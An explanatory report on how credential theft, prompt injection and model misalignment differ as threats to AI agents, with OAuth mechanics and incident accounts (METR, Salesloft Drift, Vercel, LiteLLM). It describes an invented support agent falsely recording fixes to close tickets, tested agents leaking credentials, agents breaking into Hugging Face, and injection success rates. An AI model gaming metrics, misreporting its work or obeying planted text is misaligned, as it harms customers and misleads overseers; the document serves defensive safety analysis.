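# Stolen agent credentials and model misalignment as separate threats in an AI safety case

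## What an AI agent's credentials are and what a safety case is

An AI agent is an AI model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that the model's outputs become actions in other systems, such as editing a file, sending an email or changing a record. Each of those systems requires a credential, which is anything it accepts as proof of identity or permission, such as a password, a key or a certificate. Someone who steals an agent's credentials can act as the agent even if the model behaves well.

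Theft of this kind is a different danger from misalignment, in which the model itself pursues goals or uses methods that its developers and users did not want. A developer who has to show that an agent is safe enough to use may write a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. The safety case has to address both dangers, and evidence about one often doesn't apply to the other.

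### One ticket, from login to database

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a working draft at the internet standards body IETF (Internet Engineering Task Force), describes an agent's work as a cycle. The agent program sends the model a context made up of instructions, the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. The model's output selects a tool. The program calls the tool and may feed the result back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task reaches a stopping condition.

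A broadband company might use an AI support assistant to read customers' tickets and update the customer database. A customer writes that she has moved and wants to change her billing address.

The employee who runs the assistant, its operator, logs in to its control panel with a password and a code from her phone. The panel's server then opens a session and gives her browser a long random string, which the browser sends back with every click. The server treats any request carrying that string as hers, so the string is also a credential. Someone who copies it can take over the open session without the password or the phone code, so even a good password doesn't prevent session theft. From the panel, the operator can rewrite the assistant's standing instructions, connect new tools or switch it off.

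The assistant uses a token to fetch the ticket from the ticketing system, then sends the text to the model. The model runs on its developer's servers and the broadband company pays for each use, so the request carries an API key. This is a fixed string that lets any program holding it use the service, usually until someone revokes it. The developer's server uses the key to identify the company's account and bill it.

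The model returns text that amounts to "change the billing address on this record". It has no connection to the database, so the surrounding software turns the text into a database request and attaches an access token, a short-lived pass. The surrounding software is everything in the agent system except the model: the program, its tools, servers, accounts, stored keys and logs. The database accepts the token and changes the record, and the assistant closes the ticket.

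The model never saw a credential. Kasselman and colleagues strictly require this, partly because of prompt injection, in which someone plants text that an agent reads and follows as an instruction. A model that never sees a credential cannot reveal it. Because the credentials in this example are held entirely in the surrounding software, training the model does nothing to protect them.

### How the assistant got its database token

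The crudest way to let the assistant into the database is to give it an employee's username and password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists several problems with this approach. The program has to store the password, typically in readable form. It gets far more access than its task needs, with no time limit. The employee can revoke one program's access only by changing the password, which locks out every other program that uses it. A break-in at any one program exposes the password and all the data it protects.

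OAuth is the standard way to avoid this problem. In Hardt's example, a woman wants a printing service to print photos that she keeps on a photo-sharing site. Instead of giving the printing service her password, she logs in at a server that the photo site trusts. That server then issues the printing service an access token, a string that represents the part of her authority she has delegated, with a specific scope (what the token's holder may do) and lifetime.

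For the support assistant, the employee in charge of the customer database takes the photo owner's place:

1. The assistant's software sends her browser to the authorization server, the server that issues tokens for the database.
2. She logs in there, sees that the assistant is asking to read customer records and update contact details, and approves.
3. The authorization server sends a one-time code back to the assistant's software through her browser.
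4. The software proves its own identity to the authorization server and exchanges the code for an access token.
5. The software presents the token to the database with each request.

The IETF (2026) agent draft recommends the same route for an agent that acts for a user. It also recommends that the user log in with a phishing-resistant method, such as a passkey, which replaces the password with a cryptographic key, and that the agent not use a static, long-lived secret to prove its identity in step 4.

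Access tokens expire. The sample token in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), a companion to the standard with the same main title, lasts one hour. So that the employee doesn't have to approve the assistant again every hour, the authorization server may also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential used only to obtain new access tokens. These can have the same scope as the original or a narrower one. The assistant sends the access token to the database with every request, but sends the refresh token only to the authorization server. The refresh token is more useful to a thief. A copied access token stops working within the hour, but a thief can use a copied refresh token to get new ones until it expires or someone revokes it, unless the authorization server also makes the caller prove that it is the assistant.

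The API key for the model has none of these mechanisms. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity, because the keys convey no identity, typically last a long time and are hard to replace. An IETF working group had adopted their draft by September 2026 and continued it under another name, but it remains a work in progress and is not a standard.

### What a check on a credential establishes

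When the request to change the address arrives, the database checks that the token is genuine, is still valid and has a scope that covers the change. If so, it makes the change. These checks do not identify who sent the request.

Jones and Hardt define a bearer token as one that "any party in possession of the token" can use in any way that any other holder can. A successful check therefore shows only that the caller holds the token. Concluding that the caller is the support assistant requires assuming that nobody else has a copy. Stricter designs also make the caller prove that it holds a private key, which is harder to steal, but this still relies on nobody else having the key.

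Even when nobody has stolen a credential, if the assistant works under an employee's own login, the database records her name against everything the assistant does. Security Boulevard's *Beyond Chatbots* (2025) discusses a whitepaper from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity. The first of the eight security gaps the article lists for agents is that current systems cannot distinguish a user's action from an agent's action on that user's behalf. The proposed remedy is a separate credential showing that the agent has authority to act for the user. The IETF text does something similar inside the access token, with one field for the agent and another for the user. That would help an investigator tell the employee from her assistant, but it would not expose a thief, who copies both names along with the token.

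### Three things a thief can take

Which credential goes missing determines what the thief can do.

| Stolen credential | What the thief gains | What carries out the thief's wishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| API key for the model | Access to the model, at the company's expense | The model, working on the thief's own tasks |
| Access or refresh token for the database | The agent's authority over customer records | Any program the thief likes; no model needed |
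| Operator's password or open session | Control of the agent itself | The assistant, with all its own credentials |

One harm from a stolen model credential is financial. In March 2026 attackers stole an API key from METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and used credits worth about $600,000 over three weeks. METR paid nothing because the model's developer had granted the credits for free, but other victims are billed. Techzine relays a developer's Reddit post reporting $82,314 in charges on a stolen Google key over two days in February, at a three-person startup that normally spent about $180 a month. Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for such credentials, and Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports from the same research that fraudulent charges in some cases passed $100,000 in a single day.

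A stolen key can also cause harm beyond financial loss. METR ranks keys for public models well below keys for unreleased models or for models without their usual safeguards. A thief with one of the latter could get help that the public product would refuse, which might harm people who have never dealt with the key's owner.

A thief who steals an agent's credentials for another system can use them without going through the model. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes an example from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In January 2026, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found that the site's misconfigured database exposed the API keys of 1.5 million registered agents. With an agent's key, anyone could post and send messages as that agent. The site could not have noticed, because it had no mechanism to verify whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script, according to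 Wiz's Gal Nagli, quoted in Fortune (2026). Wiz reported the fault and Moltbook fixed it within hours. The post reports no criminal use of the keys, so the case is evidence only that they were exposed.

Control of the agent is the broadest loss, because whoever controls the agent can also use its other credentials. A thief in the operator's session can tell the assistant to change the database without ever seeing the database token. There is less public evidence for this kind of theft. In February, The Hacker News (2026) reported a finding by Hudson Rock, a company that tracks password-stealing malware. One such program had copied a user's files for OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. The files included the agent's instructions, a private key for the user's device and a "gateway token", the credential for connecting to the agent. According to Hudson Rock, someone with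 the token could pose as the user's own software, or could connect to the agent remotely if the computer accepted outside connections. Hudson Rock does not report any use of the token, and thinks the malware picked up the files by accident in a broad search for secrets.

The alignment of the assistant's model matters more for some of these losses than for others. It does not matter when a database token is stolen, because the thief's requests never pass through the model. A thief with a stolen model key bypasses the support assistant, so only the safeguards that the developer built into the model and its service can limit the misuse. If the thief controls the assistant, its model might refuse an order to send the whole customer table to a stranger, but there is much less evidence that something is wrong when the order looks like routine work and comes from the operator's own account.

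### Misalignment in the same assistant

Now suppose that nobody has stolen a credential. The company judges the assistant by how many tickets it closes, and the model's training also rewarded closing tickets. A customer reports a fault that the assistant cannot fix. The model outputs an instruction to write "customer confirmed the fix" on the record and close the ticket. The surrounding software attaches its valid token, and the database accepts the change.

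No outsider was involved, but the record is false and the customer still has no broadband. This is misalignment because the model closed the ticket in a way the company did not want. The remedy is to change how the developer trains and tests the model, or to check what the assistant writes. Replacing the assistant's credentials would not help, because the same assistant would receive the new ones.

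A thief with the database token could write the same false line, and the log might show the same account making the same change. METR treats the two problems separately. Its report on the stolen key covers only outside attackers and leaves hacking by AI agents during its evaluations to a separate update.

### Claim, argument and evidence

Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms were writing safety cases for regulators long before AI developers took up the idea. A safety case has a claim, which is a statement about the system definite enough to be wrong. It has evidence, such as test results, inspections and records. The argument is the reasoning that connects them. For the support assistant, with an invented trial, a very small one might read:

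- **Claim:** No customer's record changes through the assistant's account unless that customer has asked for the change.
- **Argument:** The model requests a change only when a ticket asks for it, and only the assistant can use the assistant's account.
- **Evidence:** In a trial on 10,000 past tickets, the model requested no change that the ticket had not asked for.

The safety case covers a stated use, which here is updating records at customers' request. If the company later lets the assistant issue refunds, it needs to extend the case or write a new one.

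Even for the stated use, the evidence supports only half of the argument. The trial tests the model, and its results would have been the same if a criminal had held a copy of the database token throughout. The claim that only the assistant can use its account is about the surrounding software, so it needs separate evidence about where the company stores the token, who can read it, how long it lasts and how quickly someone can revoke it. Even perfect records on those points would not show whether the model marks broken connections as repaired.

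## Telling credential theft, injected instructions and misalignment apart

In the support assistant's small safety case, the claim that customers' records change only at their own request can be false in three ways. A thief can change records using the assistant's credentials, an outsider can use prompt injection to make the assistant change them, or the model can make a wrong change with no outsider involved.

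The first step in the safety case is to decide whether each piece of evidence is about credential theft, injected instructions or misalignment. The trial on past tickets covers misalignment but not theft, and it is relevant to injected instructions only if some of those tickets contained them.

| | Credential theft | Prompt injection | Misalignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the harmful act | The thief | Whoever planted the text | No outsider; the act starts with the model's output |
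| Whether the agent's model runs | Not if the thief uses a stolen token directly; yes if the thief takes over the agent | Yes | Yes |
| What the attacker needs | A working credential | A place to put text that the agent will read | There is no attacker |
| What traces remain | Valid requests, often with no matching model output in the agent's log | The planted text, then model output that follows it | Model output that nobody's instructions called for |
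| Which repair works | Revoke the credential and close the leak | Limit what the agent can do in response to outsiders' text | Retrain or replace the model, or check its actions |

The traces are only useful if the company keeps them. In a log of database changes alone, all three threats look the same.

### Two questions about any harm

Real incidents often combine credential theft, injected instructions and misalignment. To sort them, it helps to ask whether the harm would have happened with a perfectly aligned model, and whether it would have happened if no credential could be stolen. A perfectly aligned model here is one that always tries to do what its developers and users want, though it can still be mistaken about the facts.

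| Invented example | Happens with a perfectly aligned model? | Happens if no credential can be stolen? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A thief copies the database token and changes 500 billing addresses with a script | Yes | No |
| The assistant marks broken connections as fixed so that it can close tickets | No | Yes |
| A ticket contains text telling the assistant to change another customer's address, and it does | Possibly | Yes |
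| A thief takes over the operator's session and orders the assistant to email out the whole customer table, and it does | No | No |

The theft of METR's API key belongs in the first row. The third row is harder, because a model can have the right aims and still be wrong about who is asking. A well-aligned model would probably ignore a crude instruction in a ticket, but good aims don't help much if the planted text looks exactly like a note from a colleague. Prompt injection therefore needs its own evidence, because neither a well-aligned model nor well-protected credentials are enough to rule it out.

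Both threats matter in the last row, and fixing either one would have prevented the harm. The company could count these fixes as two barriers, but the model is the less dependable one, because an order that looked more routine could change the first "no" to a "yes".

The questions can mislead when either of two causes would be enough on its own. If a thief copies the customer table on Monday and the assistant wrongly emails it to a stranger on Tuesday, the table gets out even if the company prevents one of the two, so both answers are "yes" although both threats were real. The answers also depend on whose safety case it is. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was an outside attack for Hugging Face, but for OpenAI it was a failure of its own agents.

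### What NIST means by "agent hijacking"

The word "hijacking" can mislead here because the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses it for attacks that don't require a stolen credential. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, defines agent hijacking as a type of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts malicious instructions into data that an agent may take in. About a year later, CAISI was treating the two terms as synonyms.

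Below, "prompt injection" means hijacking in NIST's sense, and "credential hijacking" means using stolen credentials to take over an agent or the authority it holds. Anyone who finds a low "hijacking" rate in a safety case should check which of the two the testers measured.

CAISI ran its tests in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces where an agent encounters planted instructions while doing an ordinary task. An agent counts as hijacked if it completes the planted task. Against an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while new attacks that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate across five planted tasks, from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25.

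That model is long out of date, so the rates don't describe current agents. But a measured injection rate still depends heavily on how hard the testers tried, so a safety case should report their effort along with the rate. One of the five planted tasks was to send a two-factor login code to a stranger, so an injection can also be the first step of a credential theft.

CAISI's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) is an official precedent for keeping the threats apart. It mentions authentication flaws as a risk that agents share with other software, but sets them aside to focus on risks that come from the model. It divides those into adversarial attacks such as prompt injection, backdoors deliberately placed in a model, and "uncompromised models" that may still pursue misaligned objectives. This division is sensible for a request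 about what is new in agents, but a safety case must also cover the old risks. A company that listed only these three categories of threat would have no entry for a stolen token.

### The confused deputy

Prompt injection is a new form of an old problem. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) recounts a "nearly true" incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The company's billing file was in the same directory.

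One customer named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write in the billing file's directory and let it overwrite the billing records.

According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from Tymshare for the statistics and from the customer for the debugging output, but no way to specify which one to use.

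This case lies between theft and misalignment. It resembles theft because someone benefited from authority that nobody had given them, and that authority passed the system's check. But nobody copied a credential, and replacing one would not have helped, because the compiler could have misused a new permission in the same way. The case resembles misalignment because the program that rightfully held the authority carried out the harmful act itself, though the compiler had no wrong aim and did what its user asked.

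Hardy considers several repairs that don't work. A list of forbidden file names would need updating whenever someone added a sensitive file. Tymshare tried letting the compiler state which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy prefers to use a capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. The customer would hand the compiler a capability for the output file, and couldn't hand over one for the billing file without having it.

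The support assistant can be tricked in the same way, because anyone who can file a ticket can put text in front of a program with authority over every customer's record. A fix in the spirit of Hardy's work would be to issue a separate token for each ticket, valid only for the record of the customer who sent it. A planted instruction involving another customer's address would then fail even if the model followed it.

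The compiler had one advantage over an agent because its code kept the statistics and the debugging output apart, so each write had a known purpose. CAISI points out that an agent's model generally receives the developer's instructions and outsiders' text as one combined input. The surrounding software therefore has to keep track of whose request the agent is working on, so the fix for prompt injection can belong there even though nobody has stolen anything.

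### An agent that gave away its credentials

The threats can also follow one another. In *Phishing the agent*, Kirk and Daly (2026) describe tests that Okta, an identity management company, ran on OpenClaw. This is the agent whose files Hudson Rock had found among data stolen by malware. In one test, the agent ran on a small model built without the usual safety restrictions. The testers asked it only to fill in an inquiry form on the website of a fictional pie business. In the email address field, the agent entered everything in its credential store, including passwords, API keys and access tokens for GitHub, a site where programmers keep code.

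Nobody had broken in, and Kirk and Daly mention no planted instruction. By the definition used here this is misalignment, since the model used methods nobody wanted. The word may suggest more purpose than there was, because a weak model may simply have filled in a form badly. If a criminal had owned the site and used the keys, the answer to both questions would have been "no", because a well-aligned model would not have given the keys away and the criminal could have done nothing without them.

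In another test, Okta assumed that an attacker had already taken over the user's account on Telegram, the messaging app used to control the agent. The agent, this time running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave up an OAuth token. It is less clear that a perfectly aligned model would have prevented this, because the request came from the owner's account and an owner may have good reasons to ask for a token. In a further test, an agent supplied a refresh token on request and then warned that someone should revoke it.

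Kirk and Daly describe individual tests without giving failure rates, and Okta sells products for this problem. The tests show that such failures can happen, but not how often. The results still support the IETF draft's rule that the model should never see a credential.

### Malicious insiders, careless insiders and impostors

Companies have long had to distinguish the same kinds of harm among their own staff. Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) covers 7,490 incidents at 354 organizations. Careless staff caused 53% of them, malicious insiders caused 27%, and outsiders with stolen logins, which the institute calls "imposter risk", caused 20%. Incidents involving stolen logins cost the most, averaging $842,462 each, compared with roughly $747,000 for carelessness and $742,000 for malice. DTEX, which sells insider-risk software, sponsored the study. Every organization in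 it had suffered at least one material incident, so the figures don't show how common such incidents are in general.

Under some definitions, an impostor with a stolen login is not an insider, because they never had authorized access. Carnegie Mellon University's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022), for example, defines an insider threat by a person's authorized access, which that person may misuse "either maliciously or unintentionally".

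In *A Survey of Insider Attack Detection Research* (2008), Ben Salem, Hershkop and Stolfo call employees who abuse their own logins "traitors" and people who use stolen ones "masqueraders". A masquerader has the victim's password but probably doesn't know the victim's habits, so unusual activity may reveal the theft. Looking for unusual activity is much less useful against a traitor, who can do harm while behaving normally.

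The method is unreliable even against masqueraders. In a standard test, researchers inserted blocks of other people's commands into the histories of 50 computer users. The 11 detection methods that Ben Salem and colleagues compare missed between 24% and 66% of the inserted blocks.

A credential thief is like an impostor, a misaligned model is like a malicious or careless insider, and a prompt-injected agent is like an employee fooled by a con artist. The comparison helps show why one control isn't enough for all three threats, but it fails in some important ways.

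Investigators separate malice from carelessness by intent, which is often impossible to establish for a model. Okta's form-filling agent could be classed as either malicious or careless. An agent's behavior is also easier to copy than a person's, because a thief who has the agent's instructions and pays for the same model can reproduce much of what it normally does. The malware that Hudson Rock reported had copied OpenClaw's instructions along with its token. But an assistant that only updates records has narrower habits than a person, so a clumsy thief may stand out more.

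The biggest difference between stealing an employee's password and stealing an agent operator's session is that the session gives the thief the agent's labor as well as its access. An employee whose password is stolen still works for the company and may notice that something is wrong. Misalignment also spreads differently from one employee's dishonesty, because a flaw in a model is present in every agent that runs on it.

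SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has updated its insider threat guide for the first time since 2020. The new material covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive employees, but not the possibility that an AI agent is itself the insider.

### Where two surveys put these threats

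Agent security researchers have not settled on how to classify either credential theft or misalignment. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers and divides an agent system into seven layers, from the model to governance. Chu calls alignment failure without any external adversary an "agentic insider threat" and assigns it to the governance layer, which covers logs, monitoring and accountability.

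Chu concludes that no evaluation before deployment can detect the agentic insider threat. This follows from the definition, which includes only agents that behave correctly under evaluation. An assistant that falsely closes tickets during a trial is also misaligned, and the trial could catch it. The insider threat is therefore only part of misalignment, and treating the two as the same in a safety case would mean dismissing useful tests. Chu also includes dormant backdoors in the category, which is hard to reconcile with the absence of an adversary, since somebody may have planted them.

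Chu doesn't give credential theft its own class in the overview of the layers or in the list of recommended defenses. Chu mentions it mainly when discussing tool servers, the programs that connect agents to outside tools and data. One study that Chu cites found 47 malicious servers on public registries that stole credentials, ran code remotely or altered the tools' results.

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) draws on 66 studies and lists 32 families of threats. Credential theft appears in two of them, once as abuse of the agent's authority over connected services and once as a compromise of infrastructure. Both entries cite the same source for token theft. Listing it twice is reasonable, because token theft results from a failure to protect a secret and lets the thief act as the agent, but a safety case should not count one control against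 it as two.

Baek and colleagues treat misalignment more narrowly. They have a family for specification gaming, in which an agent meets a measured target while defeating its purpose, and the assistant that falsely closes tickets would fit there. They include deceptive misalignment only when it is induced by an adversary, implanted, or exploitable as a security failure. That boundary is fair for a security survey, but it leaves a gap in a safety case, because a model that deceives its users on its own can still do harm.

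### Whether the distinction matters if the damage is the same

A skeptic could say that telling these threats apart is pointless. Knowing which one produced a false record doesn't help the customer who has it, and investigators may not be able to tell from the log. Rex Booth, the security chief of the identity company SailPoint, told SecureWorld that when someone uses legitimate credentials, it is extremely hard to distinguish between malice, a mistake and a compromised account.

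The skeptic is right that some safeguards apply whatever the cause. The company should stop the assistant and cut off its access at the start of any incident. If the database limits how many records the assistant's account can change in an hour, that limit caps the damage from all three threats, so the company doesn't need to sort the evidence for it by threat.

Estimating how likely the harm is requires telling these causes apart. To use invented figures, if the chance of a wrongful change within a year is 3% from stolen credentials and 1% from misalignment, and the two are independent, the chance of at least one is just under 4%. A perfectly aligned model would only reduce that to 3%, because the risk from stolen credentials would remain.

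Chu gives a more formal argument. Take a defense that examines only one kind of data, such as the model's outputs, and an attack that changes only another kind, such as the requests that reach the database. The defense receives the same data whether or not the attack takes place. Adding it therefore leaves the probability of detecting the attack exactly where it was:

Pr(detection with the defense) = Pr(detection without it)

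This result nearly restates its assumptions, and many real controls don't meet them. If the company compares every database change with the tickets, it can catch a thief's changes as well as the model's unrequested ones. The argument justifies separate evidence for narrow controls, such as the trial on past tickets, but doesn't show that every control works against only one threat.

The fixes also differ, as they do for human insiders. *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks* (Ponemon, 2026) recommends phishing-resistant logins and password managers against credential theft, but better detection against malicious insiders, who use their own logins. If the broadband company can't tell whether a thief or the model falsified its records, it has to both replace the credentials and keep the model out of use until someone has tested it.

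## What outsiders have done with stolen agent keys and tokens

A company that loses an agent's credentials, or its investigators, will sometimes publish an account of the theft. Few of these accounts cover everything that someone writing a safety case will want to know: which credential the thief got, how it leaked, what the thief did with it and for how long, how anyone noticed, and whether a better-aligned model would have changed the outcome.

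### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many companies connect it to their accounts at Salesforce, a cloud service for sales and customer records, and Drift keeps an OAuth token for each connection. In August 2025, thieves used those tokens to copy the companies' data.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is Google's account of the theft. From August 8 until at least August 18, the thieves exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. They then searched the data for more credentials, such as passwords and keys for Amazon's cloud computing service, AWS. Google thinks this was their main purpose. The records they queried included support cases, which may contain passwords that customers pasted in. A stolen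 token that opens only customer records can therefore still lead a thief to systems that the agent never had access to.

The thieves reached all these companies through one vendor. In CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, Tyler McLellan of Google says that a single token stolen from Salesloft, which owns Drift, gave access to the tokens of any organization linked to the agent. According to The Hacker News (2025), Google's incident response firm, Mandiant, later found that an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March through June 2025, then got into Drift's AWS environment and took the customers' tokens there. When CyberScoop covered those findings in September, Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

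Counts of the victims vary widely. Google knew of over 700 potentially affected organizations, while Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers", and only 22 companies had confirmed by September that the breach affected them. Google seems to have counted every organization the thieves could have reached, so the true number could be anywhere between 22 and Google's figure.

On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens, and Google says the theft stopped there.

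Customers learned of the theft more slowly. Krebs on Security (2025) points out that on August 20 Salesloft asked them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce without indicating that anyone had stolen the old tokens. Customers who did so would have had a new token without knowing that the thieves might be searching their data for passwords. Google issued a public warning on August 26 but repeated Salesloft's assurance that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. Google withdrew that assurance two days later. The thieves had also used tokens for Drift's email feature to get into a very small number of business email accounts on August 9. Google now advised every customer to treat any token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

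Google's report doesn't explain how Salesloft noticed the theft. The thieves deleted some traces of their queries, but the logs survived, so customers could still check what had been taken. At the time of the report, Mandiant had not seen anyone use the credentials found in the stolen data, so Google inferred the danger of further break-ins from the thieves' searches.

The thieves used their own program to send requests to Salesforce with valid tokens. Drift's model was not involved, so a better-aligned model would have made no difference.

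### METR's key and the probing that followed

The theft of METR's API key in March 2026 was much smaller, but METR has published unusually full details of it, and the agent helped the thief.

A METR researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server and controlled them through a web dashboard. The researcher had deliberately put the dashboard on the public internet, behind a Google login. METR describes the dashboard as "vibe-coded", a term for software written by an AI model, usually with little human review. A fault made the login check fail open, which means that the dashboard let everyone in when the check broke. For several days, anyone who found the site could use it. METR suspects that the attacker was searching newly registered websites for AI tools that might hold keys.

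The attacker asked one of the agents for its API key and got it. The attacker also added a login key to the server to get back in later, and then used METR's model credits for three weeks. The dashboard was open only for days, but closing it did not disable the key the attacker had already copied.

This theft probably belongs in the earlier table's category of thefts that would have happened even with a perfectly aligned model, but that is less clear than for Drift because the model's own conduct played a part. If the agent had refused, the attacker would have lost the easiest way to get the key. But the attacker had enough access to the server to add a login key, and someone with that much access can often read a stored key without a model's help. METR doesn't say whether the attacker added the login key through an agent.

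The agent also had little evidence that the request came from a stranger, because the login should have kept strangers out and a request typed into the dashboard looked like one from the researcher. A model cautious enough to refuse would have provided some protection, but keeping the key where the model couldn't read it, as the IETF draft requires, would have been safer. Even then, the attacker could still have used the open dashboard to give the agents work at METR's expense.

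METR gives three reasons why it took so long to notice:

- Its evaluations routinely use a great deal of computing, and tests of unreleased models produce so many odd errors that staff were used to seeing them.
- Its usage dashboard didn't show all users the requests that the model's developer was turning away because METR had exceeded its limit.
- The credits were free, so the spending had no natural ceiling, and METR could not set a limit on that kind of key.

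Staff eventually realized that the jump in usage didn't come from any evaluation and traced it to the researcher's server. METR revoked all of the researcher's access, shut down the server, replaced every credential on it and wiped the researcher's laptop. Calif, a security consultancy, made its own assessment, and METR's investigation found no compromise beyond the one key. METR has since tightened its rules about putting its credentials on outside machines, started reviewing applications before researchers put them online, and added spending alerts to keys where it can. The researcher had never had access to unreleased models or other sensitive material, so the stolen key was one of the least dangerous METR held.

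In early May METR learned from a tip-off that attackers were targeting it again, apparently for money and perhaps for access to the most advanced models. These attackers tried passwords on METR's login services, tried to obtain OAuth tokens, scanned newly launched services and sent deceptive messages to staff. They used AI agents heavily to look for weaknesses. METR turned off nearly all its public services while it investigated.

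As far as METR knows, the attackers got nothing, though this was partly luck. During the same weeks, METR's public website for viewing test transcripts had a bug that could have let outsiders query unpublished evaluation data. Some of that data came from sensitive models and should not have been in the database. METR took the site's query service offline after the tip-off, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers had probed the same service in passing, but METR sees no sign that they found the bug.

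The alignment of METR's own agents did not affect what happened in May. The alignment of the attackers' agents may have affected it, since a model that refused to search other people's systems for weaknesses would have been less useful to them. But METR could not have tested or changed the attackers' model as part of its own safety case.

### From an AI office tool to Vercel's customers

Vercel hosts websites and web applications for other companies. In April 2026 it disclosed that an attacker had read keys that some of its customers stored there. The attack began at Context.ai, a company whose AI Office Suite let agents create documents and act in a user's other applications. The security company Trend Micro says the intrusion began around February. Context.ai gives its account in *Security Update* (2026), and a Vercel bulletin (2026) covers what happened after the attacker left Context.ai's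 systems.

| When | What the attacker had | What it opened | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About February 2026 | Malware inside Context.ai | A way into the company | Trend Micro |
| March 2026 | Access to Context.ai's AWS environment | Probably the OAuth tokens of some office suite users | *Security Update* |
| No date given | A Vercel employee's OAuth token | The employee's work account at Google | *Security Update* and Vercel |
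| No date given | The employee's Google account | The employee's Vercel account, then internal Vercel systems | Vercel |
| Disclosed April 19 | Access to those systems | Keys and other settings stored by customers | Vercel |

At least one Vercel employee had signed up for Context.ai's office suite with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions, although Vercel had never bought anything from Context.ai. Context.ai says Vercel's own settings apparently allowed an employee to do this.

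The customers' keys were in environment variables, settings that a program reads when it runs. Developers often put API keys and database passwords there. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading it back later. The attacker decrypted the ones that customers had not marked. Vercel calls these variables "non-sensitive" in its bulletin because of that setting, but they can still contain secrets, so it advised customers to treat any API keys, tokens and database credentials among them as potentially exposed.

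Context.ai had already detected the intruder in March. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate, informed one customer and shut down the AWS environment. It did not learn until April, through information from Vercel and further checks, that the intruder had probably copied users' tokens before the shutdown. Shutting down the servers would not by itself have canceled any copied tokens, because Google, not Context.ai, decides whether to accept them. Vercel similarly warns its customers that deleting a project does not stop anyone from using a key stolen from it.

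Neither company has said publicly how long the attacker was in Vercel's systems or how Vercel noticed the intrusion. Vercel first identified a "limited subset" of affected customers, later added a small number of accounts, and closed the incident on October 16. While searching its logs, it also found a few customer accounts with signs of an unrelated compromise that did not seem to have started on its systems.

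Neither company reports that any Context.ai agent did anything wrong. The agents needed the tokens to act in users' applications, so the office suite created the risk even if its agents behaved perfectly. A safety case at Vercel might not have mentioned the suite, because an employee could connect it without the company buying anything.

### The key that LiteLLM did not revoke

LiteLLM is open-source software that many AI developers use to send requests to various companies' models, with the right API key attached to each request. In May 2026 the LiteLLM team accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to its internal tool for running AI agents. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the team spotted the mistake at the time and removed the file, but did not revoke the key.

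An attacker used the exposed key in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), the team's own account, traces the attack from the key to three stolen GitHub tokens, and then to a tampered version of LiteLLM released on October 21. According to Martin, the attacker used the key to get a token with control over all of LiteLLM's code on GitHub. The tampered version contained malware that collected credentials from the computers of people who installed it.

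The release was available on the main public site for Python software for only about two hours, but Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Automated systems often download the same software many times, so this figure doesn't show how many victims there were. By late October, no affected organization had publicly confirmed a breach. But within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen AWS logins to see which AI models the accounts could use.

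The master key opened a tool for running agents, so the attacker may have been able to give those agents orders. Martin reports only that the attacker took a token from LiteLLM's tooling. On that evidence, a better-aligned model would not have prevented the attack, but revoking one key in May would have blocked the route the attacker used.

### Theft for computing power

Testing stolen logins for access to AI models fits a pattern that security researchers call LLMjacking, in which the thief uses the models and the victim gets the bill. The startup's $82,314 Google bill from February 2026 is an extreme case, about 38 years of its normal use. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG reports that the startup is in Mexico and faced possible bankruptcy after someone used its key on Google's Gemini Pro models. It is unclear how the key leaked.

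Okta mentions two other recent bills, nearly $1 million for an unnamed organization and $25,000 for a software architect. It also reports that some AI providers now detect this kind of abuse, log out the affected users and remove their saved payment cards to limit the damage.

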